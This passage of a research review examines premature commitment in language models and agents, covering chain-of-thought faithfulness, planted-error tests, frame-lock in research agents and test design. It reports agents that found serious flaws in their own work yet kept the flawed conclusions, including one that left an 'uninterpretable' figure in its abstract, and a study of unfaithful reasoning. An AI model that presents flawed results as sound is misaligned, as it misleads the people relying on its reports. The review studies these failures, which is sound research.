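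*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) repeated the comparison with other model families and found that larger Llama 2 models also relied less on their chains of thought. But a version of the measure that adjusts for models' preferences among the answer options correlated so closely with accuracy that the paper calls it too reductive a measure of reasoning.

Among newer reasoning models, size doesn't clearly predict faithfulness, which is how well the chain of thought reflects what actually led to the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) rated 12 of these models and found that the number of parameters a model uses at once explained only 7% of the variation in faithfulness. Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%, so training seems to matter more than size. These scores don't directly test when a model settles on an answer, because a model can be open about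 having settled early.

A tester could separate knowledge from entrenchment by keeping only the questions that a model gets wrong when it answers without a chain of thought, since its early answers to these don't reflect knowledge. If larger models correct fewer of these answers by the end of the chain, on questions matched for difficulty, they are more entrenched in their first answers. None of these studies reports that comparison.

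### Harder tasks and a way to train against it

Gai and colleagues found that models showed more premature confidence on harder tasks, the opposite of Lanham's result on difficulty. They used Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 467, 55 and 524 can reach 936 with (467 + 524) − 55. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a 3-billion-parameter model scored −0.276 on an easier version and −0.018 on a harder one.

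Part of this difference comes from the scoring. The Countdown experiments measured agreement with the correct answer instead of the model's own final answer. If a chain never gets near the correct answer, its agreement stays at about zero throughout, so it scores zero, the same as a chain that had the answer from the beginning. The model solved 79.2% of the easier problems but only 19.1% of the harder ones. Dividing each score by accuracy, a crude correction, gives −0.35 and −0.09, so the scoring probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

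They attribute the rest to two factors. The first, reasoning utility, is how much accuracy the model gains on a task by reasoning gradually. They estimated it by comparing a model trained to settle late with one trained to settle early. The second, reasoning accessibility, is how often the model already reasons gradually near the start of training. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model does, so if the model almost never reasons gradually on hard problems, there is little good reasoning to reinforce, even though such reasoning would improve its accuracy.

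Results from two pairs of Countdown tasks fit this account. In the pair with similar utility, the model ended up less premature on the task with higher accessibility. In the pair with similar accessibility, it did better on the task with higher utility. All four tasks are versions of one arithmetic game, so they provide only narrow evidence for a general theory.

Reinforcement learning sometimes removed the reasoning altogether, so that the model wrote only the final equation. When the researchers made one such model explain its thinking, it solved 59 of 100 problems and its explanations contained 169 flaws. A model that still wrote out its reasoning solved 98, with 2 flaws.

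Their remedy, progressive confidence shaping, adds a penalty to the usual reward. During training they interrupt each chain at six points, calculate the weighted score and subtract it from the training signal. The model therefore earns more for chains in which the correct answer emerges gradually. These are the results, with accuracy on a single attempt except where noted:

| Test | Model size | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
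|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, easier | 3 billion | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| Countdown, harder | 3 billion | 19.1% | 61.1% |
| Science questions | 1.7 billion | 68.5% | 72.6% |
| Science questions | 4 billion | 73.9% | 76.8% |
| Science questions | 8 billion | 71.7% | 77.5% |
| AIME 2025, best of 64 attempts | 1.5 billion | 36.7% | 43.3% |

On the harder Countdown problems, the share of chains with at least one flaw also fell, from 93.5% to 45.5%. The penalty also gives partial credit to failed chains that reach the right answer partway through. When the researchers applied it only to correct chains, which removes the partial credit, accuracy still rose by 24 points. This is the best evidence that settling early does harm, since a model that already had the right answers would gain little from settling later.

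The other gains are less convincing. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and the number solved rose from 11 to 13. The paper says that larger models benefit more, and the 8-billion-parameter model did gain most on science questions. But after ordinary training it scored below the 4-billion-parameter model, so its gain may reflect recovery from a poor training run.

### Planting a wrong step

If a model only defends its starting point, a mistake early in its reasoning should carry through to the end. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (*Fragile Thoughts*, 2026) tested this on school-level math word problems. They gave 13 models the first steps of a correct solution, changed the result of one calculation (for example, 9 × 4 = 15) and asked each model to finish the solution. The table gives accuracy for the eight models whose size is public.

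| Model | Parameters | Correct steps | One wrong step | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 3 billion | 80% | 22% | 58 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 95% | 39% | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 96% | 61% | 35 |
| Ministral 8B | 8 billion | 98% | 69% | 29 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 99% | 94% | 5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| Mistral Large | 675 billion | 97% | 89% | 8 |
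| DeepSeek V3.2 | 685 billion | 98% | 92% | 6 |

Recovery improves a lot between 3 billion and about 100 billion parameters, then levels off. The three Mistral models show the same improvement within one company's range, though they differ in more than size. Among the models of undisclosed size, GPT-4o mini lost 25 points, GPT-5.2 lost 7, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost nothing. In one problem, GPT-4o mini used the incorrect sum 42 + 14 = 54 and halved it. In another, Gemini labeled the planted figure a typo and recalculated it.

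This seems to conflict with Sinha and colleagues' finding that larger models are no less prone to repeating their own mistakes. But their models faced a long history of errors, while the models here faced a single error in a problem they could easily redo from the beginning.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, planted errors in the models' own reasoning. They tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using only problems that all nine had solved. They cut each model's chain at one of five points, altered it and had the model continue eight times. Some alterations added a wrong step or a false mathematical fact, while others inserted unrelated text. They counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

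Most models recovered from the alterations nearly every time. The smallest model was clearly the weakest, and alterations near the start of a chain did the most damage. The two strongest models stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps with reasoning in between. Some of the planted steps may have been harmless, because the paper's printed example of a wrong step is a correct restatement of the problem.

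The researchers also had models continue each other's altered chains, cut at 30% of their length. These are the percentages of problems on which the continuing model was robust:

| Chain continued by | Begun by R1-Distill 1.5B | Begun by R1-Distill 8B | Begun by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 65.3% | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| R1-Distill 8B | 90.8% | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 97.1% | 98.4% | 99.3% |

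Recovery depended almost entirely on which model continued the chain. A strong model could recover from a weak model's reasoning, but a good start did little to help a weak model.

Models usually recovered by expressing doubt. After most alterations, they wrote sentences such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right" more often, then returned to their normal rate within about five sentences. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the chain, the paraphrase kept the meaning but removed most of these expressions. The models then expressed less doubt and made more errors. Adding "Wait" after an alteration usually raised recovery by only a few points, so expressing doubt seems to help but not to be enough on its own.

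### When the whole direction is wrong

Models do much worse when the planted text directs them to a different problem. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested three families of reasoning models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They started the models' chains of thought with reasoning about another question, or with a complete but wrong solution to the right one.

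Larger models were better at recognising irrelevant thoughts when asked directly. But when the first tenth of an irrelevant chain of thought appeared as their own reasoning, they recovered no better than smaller models and often did worse. In the R1-Distill family, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to a complete wrong solution raised accuracy, but to no more than about half its normal level.

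Yang and colleagues read 30 failed chains of thought from the 70-billion-parameter model. In 29 of them, the model reconsidered details of the irrelevant problem at least once, but never whether it was solving the right problem. This is close to entrenchment in a frame. It also shows why counting words like "wait" can mislead, because a model can recheck every step without rechecking the frame.

In von Recum's experiment, the altered step usually followed some of the model's own sound reasoning about the problem, which the model could return to, whereas in Yang's the foreign thought came first. This may explain why the results differ, and the damage from early alterations in von Recum's data fits that explanation.

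### How recovery and early commitment can grow together

Larger models settle on an answer earlier in some experiments and recover better from planted errors in others. These findings are compatible, because an early answer can help a model detect an error. If the model's early answer is 33, a step that leads to 12 will conflict with that answer.

Suppose a small model can answer 30 out of 100 problems before it starts reasoning, and a large model can answer 80. Both recover from a planted error on every problem they can already answer, and on half of the others. The small model then recovers on 30 + 35 = 65 problems and the large one on 80 + 10 = 90. The large model looks both more committed and better at recovering, although the two are equally good at checking work on problems they can't already answer.

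Researchers who planted mistakes in a model's chain of thought have interpreted an unchanged answer in opposite ways. Lanham and colleagues took it as a sign that the model wasn't using its reasoning, while Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal count an unchanged correct answer as robustness. The final answer alone can't show whether a model that stayed correct checked the planted mistake or ignored it.

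The missing experiment is to plant a *correct* step in a chain of thought that is heading for a wrong answer. A model that checks its reasoning should reject planted errors and accept planted corrections. A model that defends its first answer will reject both, and a pliable one will accept both. Using both kinds of planted step would measure the wrongful change rate and the correction rate within the chain of thought. Existing planted-error tests mostly measure the wrongful change rate, because they use problems the models can already solve.

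## Testing whether an agent abandons a failing hypothesis

When a tester raises an objection or plants a wrong step, the evidence is already in the model's input. An agent has to find the evidence against its hypothesis on its own, and it may never find it, because the hypothesis affects where it looks.

A test that only tracks how far an agent's beliefs move can miss differences in where the agent looks for evidence. Suppose a fault lies in a program's storage code. Each search of that code has a 50% chance of exposing the fault, and searches anywhere else never do. Two agents make ten searches each. One suspects the network code, so it searches there nine times and in the storage code once, which gives it a 50% chance of finding the fault. The other searches each part five times and has a 97% chance. Both could follow Bayes' rule perfectly on everything they see, so the test would rate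 them as equally open-minded.

This is premature commitment, and it can do the most damage in long tasks, where later work builds on the early choice. But long tasks also fail for simpler reasons. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 100 dependent steps only 13% of the time. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude agents on tasks they gradually lengthened. As the tasks grew, planning and memory errors came to dominate the failures. An agent that carries on with a refuted hypothesis may no longer have the refutation in its input, so a tester should check for this before calling the agent entrenched.

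### Frame-lock in research projects

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, studied failures in whole research projects. They turned 100 published papers into tasks that described the state of the field and an open problem but withheld the paper's findings. Eight agents each attempted every task once, for a total of 800 runs averaging 92 steps. Each agent combined a model with a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and runs its commands.

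Experts read complete runs and identified 45 failure patterns. A judge agent then read the code, logs and report from every run and recorded which patterns it found. Frame-lock, getting stuck in a narrow set of hypotheses, appeared in 184 runs (23%). Re-planning failure, persisting on a dead-end path instead of making a new plan, appeared in 162 (20%).

In one case of frame-lock, the agent, running Qwen3.7 Max, was given a task about how batteries wear out. It found the paper behind the task, which diagnoses three kinds of wear by fitting a curve to a battery's voltage. The agent acknowledged that this method worked but chose instead to study how the three kinds depend on operating conditions. It hypothesized that one kind would overtake another as conditions changed. Its simulation refuted this, because the same kind dominated throughout. Instead of returning to the diagnostic problem, the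 agent reinterpreted the result as a shift between two processes within the dominant kind. In its closing review, it never asked whether it was answering the right question.

The judge had an advantage here because it had information about what the original paper measured. The task left the method open by design, and a question that differs from the paper's isn't necessarily bad. What the agent did after its own hypothesis failed is a stronger sign of entrenchment.

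Fei and colleagues trust these two labels less than most of the others, because they require judging the agent's reasoning, not just comparing its report with its files. The counts also depend on how strict the judge is. It marked another 309 runs as partial cases of frame-lock, more than for any other pattern, so the rate could be anywhere from 23% to 62%. In the published example of re-planning failure, Claude Sonnet 5 kept loading a large scanned document as images until the run crashed, although it could have extracted the text. That example doesn't involve a hypothesis.

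### Whether stronger models have fewer of these failures

Each model had 100 runs, so the counts below are also percentages. The last two columns show how often a model reviewed its own work superficially and how often it found a serious flaw but did not fix it.

| Model | Frame-lock | Re-planning failure | Superficial review | Flaw found but not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 12 | 15 | 36 | 84 |
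| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17 | 21 | 33 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 22 | 24 | 37 | 87 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 22 | 28 | 41 | 92 |
| MiniMax M3 | 23 | 16 | 40 | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25 | 11 | 18 | 84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28 | 20 | 54 | 60 |
| GPT-5 mini | 35 | 27 | 60 | 87 |

Stronger models don't consistently have fewer of these failures. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the lighter models in the group, do have the most frame-lock, but they ran in different harnesses from the other six, which all used Claude Code, so the harness may explain part of the gap. Among those six, Opus 4.8 has the fewest re-planning failures and the most frame-lock, though its differences from Sonnet 5 on both measures are small enough to be chance. The study doesn't measure capability separately, and the models differ in size, training and generation at once.

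Agents also revised the details of a strategy without questioning the strategy itself. In 96 runs, the judge found an agent adjusting minor settings when it should have widened its search. One agent tried 15 settings of the same six constants in a controller but never tried a different kind of controller. GPT-5 mini did this in the fewest runs, 5, but it also quit early in 44 of its 100 runs, so it had less time to over-tune.

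### Finding a flaw and keeping the conclusion

In 660 of the 800 runs (82.5%), the agent found a serious flaw during self-review and delivered its conclusion anyway. This was the most common of the 45 patterns.

In one of these runs, an agent compared two ways of forecasting a building's heating and cooling load, a simple method and a neural network, and reported that the simple method did 22.4% better. The agent noticed that the network had barely learned anything, and wrote in its own review that the headline finding was "uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or added a one-line comparison with a naive forecast, but it did neither and left the 22.4% figure in the abstract.

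The instructions may explain some of this. They told agents to append a critical review naming the weakest point in the argument, but not to repair the report afterward. They did ask agents to hedge the final conclusion if the evidence was weak, so an agent that left a broken result unqualified still didn't follow the instructions.

A low count in the last column of the table isn't necessarily good either, because an agent can't ignore a flaw it never found. Gemini 3.5 Flash has the lowest count, 60, but it reviewed its work superficially in 54 runs, compared with 18 for Opus 4.8. Opus seems to have been better at criticising its work but no better at acting on the criticism. A proper comparison would need the share of discovered flaws that each model fixed.

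Fei and colleagues suggest that a harness could reject a report until the agent changes either the flawed result or the claim based on it, but they did not test this. They argue that frame-lock is harder to fix from outside, because the harness has nothing to compare with the first hypothesis if the agent never considers a second.

### Starting from a good or a bad belief

Finished projects don't show what an agent would have done if it had started with a different idea. Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) varied the starting idea in *DEEPREWIND*. They used Open Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes a report, with GPT-4o as its model. For each question, they ranked five competing beliefs by plausibility and started the agent from either the most or the least plausible one. In a third condition, the agent started from a single proposition based on the question.

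They counted how often the agent accepted a conclusion that its own later evidence overturned. They also measured recall, the share of the answer key's findings that appeared in the final report. The table compares the ordinary agent with one that uses DeepRewind, a control system they built to prevent and repair premature commitments. The recall figures are for DRBench, one of two sets of 100 tasks.

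| Starting belief | Overturned, ordinary | Overturned, DeepRewind | Recall, ordinary | Recall, DeepRewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most plausible | 24.0% | 8.5% | 17.5% | 20.5% |
| Single proposition | 31.7% | 13.1% | 16.2% | 19.6% |
| Least plausible | 46.4% | 20.2% | 12.9% | 17.9% |

When the ordinary agent started from the least plausible belief, later evidence overturned almost half of the conclusions it accepted. Some increase in overturned conclusions is unsurprising, because an implausible belief is more likely to be wrong. The agent's reports also contained about a quarter fewer of the expected findings, and this drop in recall is better evidence that a bad start does lasting harm. The questions and search tools were the same in both conditions and only the starting belief differed, so the comparison works much like the fresh-copy test.

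The share of overturned conclusions has a serious weakness as a measure of entrenchment, because an agent that never looks for contrary evidence would score a perfect 0%. The measure also doesn't show whether the ordinary agent dropped a conclusion once its own evidence contradicted that conclusion.

In another experiment, the researchers planted evidence before the agent began its research. The ordinary agent avoided adopting the planted position without independent support in 38–61% of runs, depending on the kind of evidence. DeepRewind raised this to 72–83%. But some of the planted evidence was rated 0.85 out of 1 for reliability, so accepting it provisionally may have been reasonable.

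### How DeepRewind blocks and repairs commitments

DeepRewind records which sources support each claim and which plans and draft passages depend on it. Before the agent accepts a conclusion, a language model predicts the consequences of accepting it. The system then scores, from 0 to 1, how much the conclusion would narrow the range of hypotheses, how much contrary evidence the agent would set aside, and how much work it would have to redo if the conclusion proved wrong. It averages the three scores and multiplies the result by the estimated chance that later research will fail to expose a contradiction. If the product is above 0.35, the system blocks the conclusion. It also blocks any claim with substantial evidence on both sides and a probability near 0.5.

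In one of the paper's examples, an agent researches whether renewable energy with storage or a mix that includes nuclear power would better supply a carbon-free grid. It gives renewables a probability of 0.62 and the mix 0.38. Committing fully to renewables would remove nearly all of the remaining uncertainty, for a narrowing score of 0.96. Suppose also that 40% of the evidence on the claim contradicts it, which scores 0.4, and that six plans and passages depend on it, which the formula converts to 0.9. The three scores average 0.75. If later research has a 50% chance of missing a contradiction, multiplying the average by 0.5 gives 0.38, and the system blocks the commitment. The agent can then look for more evidence, such as how renewable grids perform in extreme weather.

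When strong contrary evidence lowers the probability of a conclusion it had allowed to below 0.5, the system withdraws the conclusion and marks the plans and draft passages that depend on it as out of date. It keeps any finding that has independent support, so the agent doesn't have to start again.

Blocking commitments raised recall more than repairing them did. From the single proposition, recall rose from 16.2% to 17.8% with repair alone, to 19.0% with blocking alone, and to 19.6% with both.

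Abaskohi and colleagues ran the starting-belief test only on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so it can't show whether newer models recover better from a bad start. They did test the complete system with newer models, and it raised GPT-5.4's recall by 3.8 percentage points, from 36.5%, and GPT-4o's by 3.4 points. GPT-5.4 still benefited from the controls, but this doesn't show how often it committed too early without them.

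### Why a settled agent isn't necessarily wrong

A warning during the run would be more useful than a diagnosis afterwards. Mehta and Datta looked for one in the hidden state of Llama-3.1-70B, the numbers a layer of the model uses to represent the text so far. They compared this state at the fourth step of repeated runs on the same question. The more similar the states were across runs, the less the runs varied in length (correlation −0.35). The same pattern appeared in two other models.

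Differences in retrieved text mostly explain the association between hidden states and variation in length. Runs that had retrieved similar text also had similar hidden states and behaved similarly. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted the variation in length better than the hidden states did (−0.63), and controlling for it left no association with the hidden states. On hard questions, there was no association even before this control.

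The signal also doesn't identify errors, since average similarity was 0.93 where the agent kept returning to a wrong answer and 0.90 where it was nearly always right. Similar hidden states indicate stable behaviour, but the experiment didn't measure whether settling early kept the agent from evidence that would have changed its path.

Mehta and Datta also told the agent, at the third step, to commit to a strategy. This reduced the variation in run length by 28% compared with a neutral instruction of the same length, but accuracy barely changed (90.8% and 90.2%). A developer who judged quality by consistency would have wrongly concluded that the agent had improved.

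### Dropping ideas too soon and the project too late

An agent can also abandon a good hypothesis after a weak test. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observed both this error and entrenchment in the same projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished AI papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

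In one project on the personas that language models adopt, the agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods. It got basic positive results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours.

In the other project, the agent had to design a detector that warns when the kind of data a model receives has changed. It tried and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly based on small or artificial tests. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to argue that no such detector could exist. One of the original authors called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

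Both agents began with their most ambitious hypotheses and rejected them after weak tests. That left them with their least interesting ideas, which they kept pursuing. The agent's own reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They could have given the question to a copy of the model that knew nothing of the failed approach, but they rarely did. The lack of a revision step may explain some of the 82.5% in the earlier study, but it can't explain these agents' persistence, because they had days to revise and repeated reviews to work from. However, the task required a paper, which may have encouraged them to write up a negative result.

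When a test of a rival method overturned the personas paper's main claim, the agent dropped the claim, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent hid unfavourable results. The agents readily revised individual claims but never restarted the project. This fits Opus 4.8's low re-planning count and relatively high frame-lock count in the 800 runs, though both comparisons are rough.

More thinking time didn't remove the problem. In trial runs with reasoning turned off, Opus 4.8 had the same failures, and its writing and literature reviews were worse. The researchers also repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting. That agent also failed to make a novel contribution, but it spent most of its budget moving from one hypothesis to another and scaled up a candidate solution only when little money was left. It may have settled too late, although one run can't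 establish a difference between the models.

### When persistence helps

Agents often switch to an easier problem when they fail to make progress on the important one. In one of the 800 research runs, an agent had to improve its average score across six problems. It beat the reference result on four, but a score of −12.1 on another lowered the average to −2.03. The agent correctly identified this score as the main obstacle, made one unsuccessful attempt to improve it, and returned to a problem on which it had already beaten the reference. Improving that score from 0.38 to 0.79 raised the average by only 0.07.

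In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tried to prevent this kind of retreat. They used Station, an environment in which six agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and read one another's papers. They added a supervisor that makes each agent propose a direction and stay with it for a minimum period. They also made agents pause regularly to consider whether their work was important and whether they were about to give up too early.

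The agents worked on the research questions of three published papers without access to the findings. On average, they rediscovered 62.7% of the main findings, compared with 15.4% for Codex Multiagent-v2, a system in which one agent delegates work to others. In the task on whether a game-playing program forms plans, removing both additions lowered the share of findings rediscovered from 75.8% to 57.9%. Agents also changed direction less often with the additions in place.

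This is moderate evidence that the agents had been switching too readily. Du and Chung removed the supervisor and the periodic reflection together, so the drop doesn't show which one mattered. GPT-5.5 also wrote all the reflections, whichever model the agent used, so some of the benefit may have come from a second opinion rather than persistence. The experiment used a fixed mixture of models and didn't compare more and less capable ones.

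This result is compatible with DeepRewind, which improved research by stopping agents from committing to an answer early. Station's supervisor enforces commitment to a line of research, and an agent can work on one question for a week while remaining unsure of the answer. The detector agent did almost the reverse, rejecting its ideas within hours and then committing to a sweeping negative conclusion. Counting changes of direction would not distinguish these cases, so a tester should record separately when an agent changes its question, its method and its answer.

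### Choosing experiments and knowing when to stop

Newer models might also be better at choosing experiments. A tester could measure this by how much computing power each model needs to reach a given result. Each model would design the experiments and draw the conclusions, but the same coding agent would run the experiments for all of them, so differences in programming skill would matter little.

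But greater efficiency wouldn't necessarily mean that a model drops bad ideas sooner. Suppose an older model spends 40 hours of computing on an idea that fails and 60 on one that works. A newer model that reaches the same result in 50 hours is twice as efficient, but it could have got there in several ways:

| | Hours on the failing idea | Hours on the working idea | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40 | 60 | 100 |
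| Newer model that starts with the better idea | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Newer model that drops the bad idea sooner | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Newer model that runs cheaper experiments | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The third row is the only one where the model has clearly become quicker to abandon an idea. In the second row, it never had a bad idea to abandon, so the result doesn't show what it would do with one. In the last row, it uses the same share of its computing on the failing idea as the older model did.

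Wasted computation lowers an efficiency score, so a badly entrenched model would struggle to score well. But a model could become much more efficient by choosing better initial hypotheses and still pursue the occasional bad one for as long as before.

A tester could measure this directly by starting the agent on an idea that is bound to fail and recording how much computing it uses after the first result that clearly refutes the idea. Other runs should start from a sound idea and include one misleadingly poor result. An agent that immediately drops the idea in both kinds of run is impatient, and would look efficient only in the runs where the idea was bad.

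## Running the comparison across models of different capability

To compare models fairly, a tester first has to decide which kind of capability they should differ in. Every available comparison changes something else as well:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What else can change |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes within one family | Developer, generation and most of the training data | Post-training, and how much the model knows |
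| One model with thinking on and off | The weights (the model's learned parameters) | The habits that post-training left in each mode |
| An ordinary model and its reasoning-trained version | Size and original training | Everything else the extra training taught, including how readily the model agrees with users |
| Successive generations | Developer | Size, data, post-training and usual length of thinking |

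Post-training is the hardest of these to hold constant. Developers post-train each size separately, and may train small models partly on the output of larger ones. Models with no post-training avoid this problem, but many can't follow a two-turn test. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared scores on safety tests with general capability, and found that sycophancy rose with capability about as consistently in models without post-training for chat as in chat models. Post-training therefore probably didn't create that trend.

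Switching thinking on and off keeps the weights the same but doesn't remove the influence of post-training. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and then asked the model whether it would take resources it didn't need. With thinking off, it declined 30 percentage points less often than a copy trained only on sound advice, but with thinking on, the gap was about one point.

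One of Kaplan's explanations is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers without thinking first. Ordinary post-training could also train the model to respond differently with and without thinking, and a tester might mistake that difference for an effect of thinking. Replacing the thinking with meaningless filler is a useful control. In Kaplan's experiment, filler reduced the gap from 23 points to 15, while the same amount of real reasoning reduced it to 5. The filler effect is uncertain, but it suggests that part of the change came from having a thinking phase at all.

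Comparisons between generations also need dated version names. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### Choosing a capability score

Within one model family, the number of parameters is enough to measure capability. When the comparison varies thinking time, the measure is the number of tokens the model actually used. Comparing models from different generations or developers requires a general capability score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI.

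The index combines 41 benchmarks. Few models have taken all of them, so it uses models that took several to work out how hard each benchmark is relative to the others. It gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*, chosen to fit this formula to the known scores:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08, so a model with a capability of 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near either end are weak evidence of its capability.

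A single score is a reasonable measure of capability because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. But Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a weaker second dimension, which separates models that are good at agent tasks but worse at vision and mathematics. If entrenchment in agents depends on that dimension, a single score will partly miss that relationship.

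Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says the index's coverage of smaller models is patchier. The index also scores some models separately for each thinking setting, so the tester should use the score for the setting they tested.

If models have no index score, a tester can compute one as Ren and colleagues did. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks, put every benchmark on the same scale, and found the weighted combination that best spread the models apart (the first principal component). This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the scores.

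They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and the results of each safety test. It was 0.82 for a test of ethical knowledge. For sycophancy it was −0.67, where the negative sign means that more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, but if more capable models still defer more to users, sycophancy will hide more of their entrenchment.

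Their calibration results show that the choice of measure matters. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.955, while another common measure of calibration error correlated at only 0.20. A researcher who compared models by Brier score would mostly have been measuring accuracy again. A tester should check how strongly any entrenchment measure correlates with accuracy before relating it to capability.

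### Relating entrenchment to capability

The tester gives every model the same items, each of which starts the model in a wrong frame and then supplies good evidence against it. For each model and item, let *k* be the share of runs in which the model keeps the wrong frame. The regression is

*k* = item effect + family effect + *b* × *C* + *g* × *p* + error

*C* is capability, and *p* is the probability that a fresh copy of the model that hasn't seen the frame gives to the right answer. The item effect allows for some items being more misleading than others. The family effect allows for lasting differences between developers, so *b* depends on differences between models in the same family. If *b* is 0.005, a model 20 points higher on Epoch's index keeps the wrong frame 10 percentage points more often. A second regression, on items with right frames and bad evidence, shows how the wrongful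 change rate varies.

Including *p* in the regression adjusts for first-answer accuracy, which would otherwise distort the comparison. But if *p* rises almost in step with *C*, the regression can't separate their effects. Writing items about invented systems and records solves this, because weak and strong models start out equally uncertain about them.

Two models with the same overall accuracy may still make different kinds of errors, so matching them on accuracy alone isn't enough. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, asked three models to check their wrong answers to school mathematics problems. DeepSeek's chat model, which got 94% right at first, corrected 16.7% of its errors. GPT-3.5 got 66% right and corrected 26.8%, and Claude 3 Haiku got 70% right and corrected 29.1%. Li attributes this to stronger models making fewer but deeper errors. By the models' own classification,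 77% of DeepSeek's errors were in logic or in setting up the problem, compared with 38% of GPT-3.5's.

The strongest model made only 30 errors, and the margins of error overlap, so this illustrates the problem but is not good evidence of a trend. One solution is to put the same wrong answer in every model's earlier turn. The answer should appear as the model's own, because Gemma no longer tended to stick with an answer when Kumaran and colleagues attributed it to another model.

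The regression also has fewer independent observations than it seems to. If a tester runs four sizes from each of three families, the 12 models provide only three independent estimates of the trend, because sizes within a family share data and training methods. Suppose the rate of keeping wrong frames rises by 2, 6 and 10 percentage points from the smallest to the largest model in the three families. The average rise is 6 points with a standard error of 2.3, so *t* = 2.6. With three families, *t* would have to exceed 4.3 to reach the usual significance level, so the result is not significant even though all three trends go the same way.

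Testing more items makes each family's estimate more precise, but it doesn't show whether a fourth family would behave the same way. If the tester counts only the direction of each trend, it takes six families all trending in the same direction to reach significance (*p* = .031). A tester with three families can still report the trends in those three.

### How many items the test needs

Published results provide a starting point. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, the difference of 0.031 between reasoning models and their counterparts had a *t* of 1.45 over 30 items. Dividing the difference by *t* gives a standard error of 0.0214, and multiplying that by √30 gives a standard deviation between items of 0.117. The number of items needed to detect the same difference is

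*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.117² ÷ 0.031² = 112

The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%. With 30 items, Kraishan could reliably detect only differences of about 0.06 or more, twice the difference he found.

The estimate of 112 items is low because the standard deviation behind it, 0.117, comes from averaging four pairs of models, which smooths out some of the variation. For GPT-5.1 alone, with thinking on and off, the published figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.22, so detecting a difference of 0.031 would take about 390 items. The true difference may also be smaller than 0.031, and detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many items. The tester should therefore base the number of items on the smallest difference that would matter, not on the one observed.

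The calculation counts items and not calls. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that separates the variation between items from the noise in repeated calls:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*V* + *N*₁ ÷ *K* + *N*₂ ÷ *K*) ÷ *d*²

*V* is the variance between items in the true difference between the models. *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the variances of each model's answers across repeated runs of the same item, *K* is the number of runs per item, and *d* is the difference to detect. More runs per item reduce the noise terms but leave *V* unchanged.

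Suppose each model's chance of keeping a wrong frame is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. Then *V* is 1/12 and each noise term is 1/6. (Miller's own example gives 1/9 for *V*, but his formula gives 1/12.) These are the items needed to detect a difference of 10 percentage points:

| Runs per item | Items needed | Calls per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 327 | 327 |
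| 10 | 92 | 920 |
| No limit | 66 | No limit |

Writing more items therefore saves calls, and repeating items saves writing. No amount of repetition makes 30 items enough.

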